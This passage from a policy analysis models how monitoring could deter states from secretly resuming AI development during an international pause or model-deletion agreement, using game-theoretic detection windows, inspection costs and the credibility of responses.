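Even good inspectors may find cheating too late, so an agreement also has to discourage states from trying. Gan links the two problems by modeling a pause between a leader and a follower and asking how much monitoring would make secret progress not worth the risk.

If the follower cheats, its speed at time *t* is

*a* *r* e^(*γt*) + *δG*

The first term is the follower's own research, where *a* is the starting speed and *r* rises as the follower's AI systems get better at research. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, as in the simpler version given earlier. In the main example, this learning closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

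Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it does its own research twice as fast. Catch-up time therefore falls during the pause.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which the main example sets at zero. Suppose inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is

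1 − e^(−*mw*)

Gan then gives each outcome a value to the country concerned. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. A cheater caught in time falls back to the race, so cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, *p*, satisfies

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. Combining this with the previous formula gives *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. A shorter window therefore requires faster detection.

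Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. The gain over an open race is 1.5 and monitoring costs 27*m*, where *m* is the average number of findings per month, so *m* can be at most 0.056, or one finding every 18 months. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that deters (months) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
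|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring would leave both countries worse off than a race, which has a value of 1.0, so they would no longer agree to the monitoring.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. Cooperation can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot begin if it costs twice as much. The date comes forward to month 10.9 if restarting is delayed by two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both sides agree to do the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes more valuable to both, and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

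The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much winning an AI race is worth relative to mutual restraint, which the model values at 2.5. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but real inspectors would raise false alarms and governments would argue about them. Its most reliable result is that the window shrinks over time, which happened in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

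The monitoring in the table is also meant to deter cheating, which takes much less monitoring than stopping it. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to find cheating about every five months on average. That would cost more than three times what either country would accept. A government that doubts its rival will calculate as Gan assumes may therefore want more monitoring than the agreement can support.

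### Rivals with equal resources

Gan also considers a follower that has the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader. It is still six months behind when the pause begins. If it starts cheating *d* months into the pause, it catches up in

ln(1 + (1 − e^(−6*γ*)) e^(−*γd*)) / *γ*

months, where *γ* is (ln 2)/12. That gives 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. All three are below the 6.9 months that the agreement needs, so cooperation cannot begin. At half the monitoring cost the necessary window falls to 3.4 months, and the formula then allows about five months of cooperation.

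Gan does not apply the model to deleted AI models, but this case is probably the closest to a former leader rebuilding one. The former leader's old code and records, which Gan's follower lacks, could make it even faster. The main example better fits a laggard rebuilding its model.

Deletion also slows the response. A leader in Gan's pause can restart at once because it still has its model, but a government that has deleted its model has to rebuild it first. If rebuilding takes three months, about as long as the former leader needs in the earlier example, interpolating between Gan's results puts the end of cooperation at around month 7 instead of month 18.9. This extension of Gan's results is only a rough guide, but it suggests that mutual deletion may need better monitoring than a mutual pause.

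### How long would be long enough

The obvious target is one year, taken from the Iran deal, where it was meant to leave time to detect and reverse a violation. Some of the reasoning carries over to AI, since governments would probably argue over evidence of a secret data centre for about as long as over evidence of a secret enrichment plant. But the Iran target depended on inspectors who already knew the country's declared plants well, and AI has no comparable inspection system.

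The September 2026 proposal to limit an AI pause by its breakout time calls for at least two to three years, on the grounds that AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment. An agreement designed for three years might provide only one year, which would still give slow institutions time to react, while an agreement designed for one year might provide only four months. The proposal acknowledges that the choice of one year as the minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

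This is a sensible way to allow for error, but the target would be very hard to meet. The proposal aims to delay AI that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks, and its author thinks self-improving AI may be only one to two years away. The author would therefore destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. In the earlier example, a former leader can replace a deleted model in about three months, so limits on chips and research would have to provide most of the two to three years.

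Judged by the 10th percentiles in the example, only the laggard meets a one-year target at relinquishment, and two years later it falls about six weeks short. The secret programme falls short from the start. If the parties to an agreement set its limits only once, at signing, they would have to start well above the target or accept that reconstitution times will fall below it.

Under the proposal, the body in charge would instead adjust the limits. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model. If someone published the weights of a model above the agreed level, the body could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. Gan similarly suggests shortening the detection deadline over time or ending the pause earlier.

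Some limit of this kind is necessary, but it would soon be too low to check reliably by satellite. The limit of about 40,000 H100-equivalents calculated earlier makes the final training run for a model like Grok 4 take at least a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that limit would have to fall to about 13,000 after one year and 4,400 after two. It would drop below 10,000, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, after about 15 months. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the limit is below 10,000 from the start.

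Adjustable limits would also be unpopular. A state that had kept every promise could have to give up another model because of a leak elsewhere, and its companies would have trouble planning around models that an international body might order them to destroy. The parties could reduce disputes by agreeing in advance to lower the chip limit every year unless they all accept evidence that progress has slowed. They would still have to base that schedule on a rate of progress that experts disagree about.

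### What inspections reveal

Tighter limits need closer inspection, which Daley warns exposes more secrets. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a state can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. AI increases the risk because a rival can store harmless-looking reports and analyse them later with better AI.

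Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so opponents of the agreement demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He points out that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and did not come from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

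Reconstitution time is especially awkward to estimate well because inspectors need information that a rival would want for planning a race or an attack. Inspectors need to know how many chips a state can gather, how efficient its training methods are, and which staff matter most.

Daley's warning also makes Gan's results look optimistic, because Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm from exposed secrets. Plan A's advocates expect the equipment to be cheap, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If governments value the exposed secrets as highly as the resources they spend on monitoring, the total burden doubles, which is enough to prevent an agreement in Gan's main example.

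Daley proposes designing systems that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what the systems have recorded. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether these methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, though it took two decades.

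### Which responses are credible

A warning helps only if a government acts on it. In Gan's model, the government responds by restarting its own programme, which it will do only if racing is better than waiting. Racing is better in the main example, because restarting recovers an expected 1.2 in strategic value and loses 0.8 to development spending and added risk of catastrophe.

Those figures assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when both countries race. Gan's baseline scenario assumes an 80 percent chance. At that level the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the shrinking window ends cooperation at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the beginning,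 but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

Any agreement that relies on the threat of restarting the race has a serious weakness. Governments that sign because they think a race would be disastrous will find it hard to persuade a cheater that they would join one. Parties that have deleted their models would also be slow to respond, and their response could set off the kind of rearmament race that Schelling feared.

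Other responses aim to stop the rebuild. Daley suggests graduated steps, such as closer inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. A government is more likely to carry out these threats because doing so harms it less, but they may not work before a short training run ends. Sabotage or an attack on the data centre could work sooner. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage already restrains AI projects, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a war, and the attacker has to know where all the chips are. If the rebuilder has already copied the weights elsewhere, destroying the chips does little to stop the rebuild.

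The parties could gain time most easily by agreeing on the response before anyone cheats. If that cut the time needed to decide from 60 days to 10, inspectors would have 109 days instead of 59 to find the secret programme two years after relinquishment. They would even have 19 days to catch the former leader at relinquishment. But a response agreed in advance leaves little time to discover that the alarm was false, so the first step should be easy for governments to reverse. Switching off the suspected data centre while inspectors visit would be such a step if the state allowed it, and a refusal would be evidence of cheating.

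An open rebuild may also be more likely than a secret one. One member of the Plan A team puts the chance of the deal breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years at about 50 percent, and the chance of a secret project overtaking it, or coming close enough to force a response, at about 20 percent. These are personal guesses about a different kind of agreement. But if they are roughly right, governments should worry at least as much about how fast they can respond to an open rebuild as about whether they can detect a secret one.

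### If a short lead is decisive

A response that comes too late to prevent the leader from being overtaken means defeat only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack. Gan's main example treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself, but he also shows that the leader can recover. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader after a year. It then has nobody to learn from and advances at only about 13 percent of the speed the leader would manage. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6.

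When countries have equal capability and compute, one that cheats takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress. If even the smallest lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how long a lead must be to be decisive.

| Lead needed to win | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It cannot begin |
| 9 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 12.4 months |
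| 18 months | 22.8 months |

Daley also argues that a country that expects a large lead to bring lasting dominance has no reason to accept monitoring while it is ahead, although its rival would welcome monitoring.

When two developers delete equally good models and can rebuild equally fast, a cheater's lead lasts as long as its rival takes to notice the rebuild. A three-month lead with a 2026 model may matter little if the model mainly writes software, but it could matter a great deal if the model can break into well-protected networks and the rival has nothing comparable to defend them with. A government that believes a three-month lead would be decisive cannot rely on rebuilding in reply. It would have to stop its rival's rebuild before completion, or insist that the rival give up enough chips to make a quick rebuild impossible.
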